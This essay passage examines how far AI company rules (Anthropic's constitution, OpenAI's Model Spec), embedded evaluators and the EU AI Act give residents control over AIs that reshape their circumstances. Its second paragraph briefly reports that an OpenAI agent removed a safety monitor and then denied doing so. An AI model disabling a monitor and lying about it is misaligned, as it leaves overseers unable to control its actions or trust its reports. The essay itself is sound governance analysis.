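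Anthropic builds a limit of roughly this type into its Claude models. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the company requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Testers would have trouble finding out whether such a rule keeps Claude from considering these actions at all or only makes Claude reject them, because it would refuse either way. The difference might appear only under unusual pressure, when an AI that considers such an action could find a reason to take it.

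Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently treats training as sufficient. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic puts safety ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules. A week before publishing those rules, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

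If the training did become reliable, residents would be much safer, and most of them would care more about that than about any theory of freedom. But they would still depend on the company, which could retrain the AI next month. Training would amount to control by residents only if they had a say in the values, could test whether the AI had acquired them, and could stop the company from changing them. Pettit's strict view seems right about values that a company installs and can alter by itself, but too strict about values that people have chosen together and can check.

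*People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in November 2026, instead calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would restrict the AI's power directly, so they fit republican theory better than relying on the AI's good values does. They would also keep auditors, courts and voters useful. But someone has to set the limits, and the same statement praises commercial competition for driving progress. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to set them high.

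### What the companies promise

Anthropic's constitution strongly protects people who talk to Claude. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases to persuade anyone, and should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic adds that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than if one person did the same. These protections would serve a resident well if Claude wrote to her about green electricity.

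Claude's honesty rules apply less clearly when an AI changes a resident's tariff or street. They cover what Claude itself asserts, and Anthropic says they do not settle whether Claude should help someone else with a task that involves manipulation. If a council asked Claude to design prices that exploited residents' inattention, Claude would have to judge the request by how much harm it might do. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The resident is one of those other people, so she has some protection from harm but no say in what Claude designs.

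The constitution also falls short of Schmidt's transparency condition. Anthropic publishes its rules on what businesses may tell Claude to do, so people can know that a business might have Claude withhold information, but they cannot see what a particular business has told it. The council could therefore instruct Claude not to discuss how it sets tariffs, although it could not have Claude deceive residents in ways that harmed them. Anthropic also says it may use some of its more specialised guidelines in training without publishing them widely.

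In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules, organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

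Mowshowitz quotes passages from OpenAI that are central to the dispute about choice engines. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. Applied to residents, this rule would exclude the personalised default, because it rests on the same kind of prediction.

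However, OpenAI wrote the passage about users, and in the city the users would be council staff. Newsroom America describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously, in part out of respect for human autonomy. This makes a model less likely to start ruling people for their own good, but more likely to carry out whatever the people directing it want.

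Mowshowitz also reports that users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Previously, only OpenAI could change that rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, because of what users could already do. The rule is important for residents because much of an AI's effect on their circumstances would be a side effect of work it was doing for someone else.

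OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new rules. This gives people some influence, but they don't share it equally, and the company decides what to do with their answers.

### Inspectors inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic now give outside evaluators inside access to their work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

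This is better than trusting a company's description of itself, especially on whether training has worked. Some limits on publication are also reasonable, because a report could reveal a security flaw before the company has fixed it. But an outsider can't tell whether a redaction hides a security flaw or something embarrassing. Delaying publication can also matter if the company releases the model in the meantime.

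Assessors can warn people, but a warning does not stop anything unless a government, a court or the company acts on it. Where assessors have access through an agreement with the company rather than by law, they speak only with its permission, like Pettit's worker. They also study whether a model is safe in general, so they would not normally check whether a city had used it to overcharge people who ignore their mail.

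### What European law forbids

Law can bind companies whether or not they agree. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a system only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Nobody has to prove that the distortion was intentional.

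This ban would not cover the congestion charge, the street closures or the tram. They change what residents can do or what it costs, but residents can still make an informed decision about how to travel. The ban probably wouldn't cover the common green default either, if every bill explained the default.

The personalised default comes closest, because the neighbour doesn't know why he pays what he does. But a court might not regard $180 a year as significant harm, and it could be hard to say what decision he made, since he did nothing. A second ban covers only systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It could apply if the AI charged people with dementia more, but carelessness with post isn't one of the vulnerabilities it covers.

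The Act therefore protects how people decide, while other laws, such as those on planning, taxes and consumer contracts, cover most changes to their circumstances. It also has less force against a council than against a company. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies. The bans apply to what a system does, so a republican would point out that they do not cover power that nobody has used.

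### The people whose circumstances change

The companies' rules give roles to the model's developer, the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. Assessors have a role by agreement, and regulators by law. The café owner whose street the AI closes may have none. OpenAI wants its models to attend to her circumstances, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid harming her, but a kind master would do the same. Under the AI Act, she could complain to a public authority if she thought someone had broken the law, but that would not help her if the closure was legal.

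When an AI belongs to a council, ordinary democracy may give residents enough control over it, because they can vote and go to court. They have much less recourse if a private company's AI reshapes the market they work in, or if the developer is in another country.

A council could give residents some control by letting an elected panel of residents write the instructions that the AI treats as coming from the developer. Under OpenAI's order of authority, officials using the system could not override the panel. OpenAI still could, because it sets the boundaries and trains the model.
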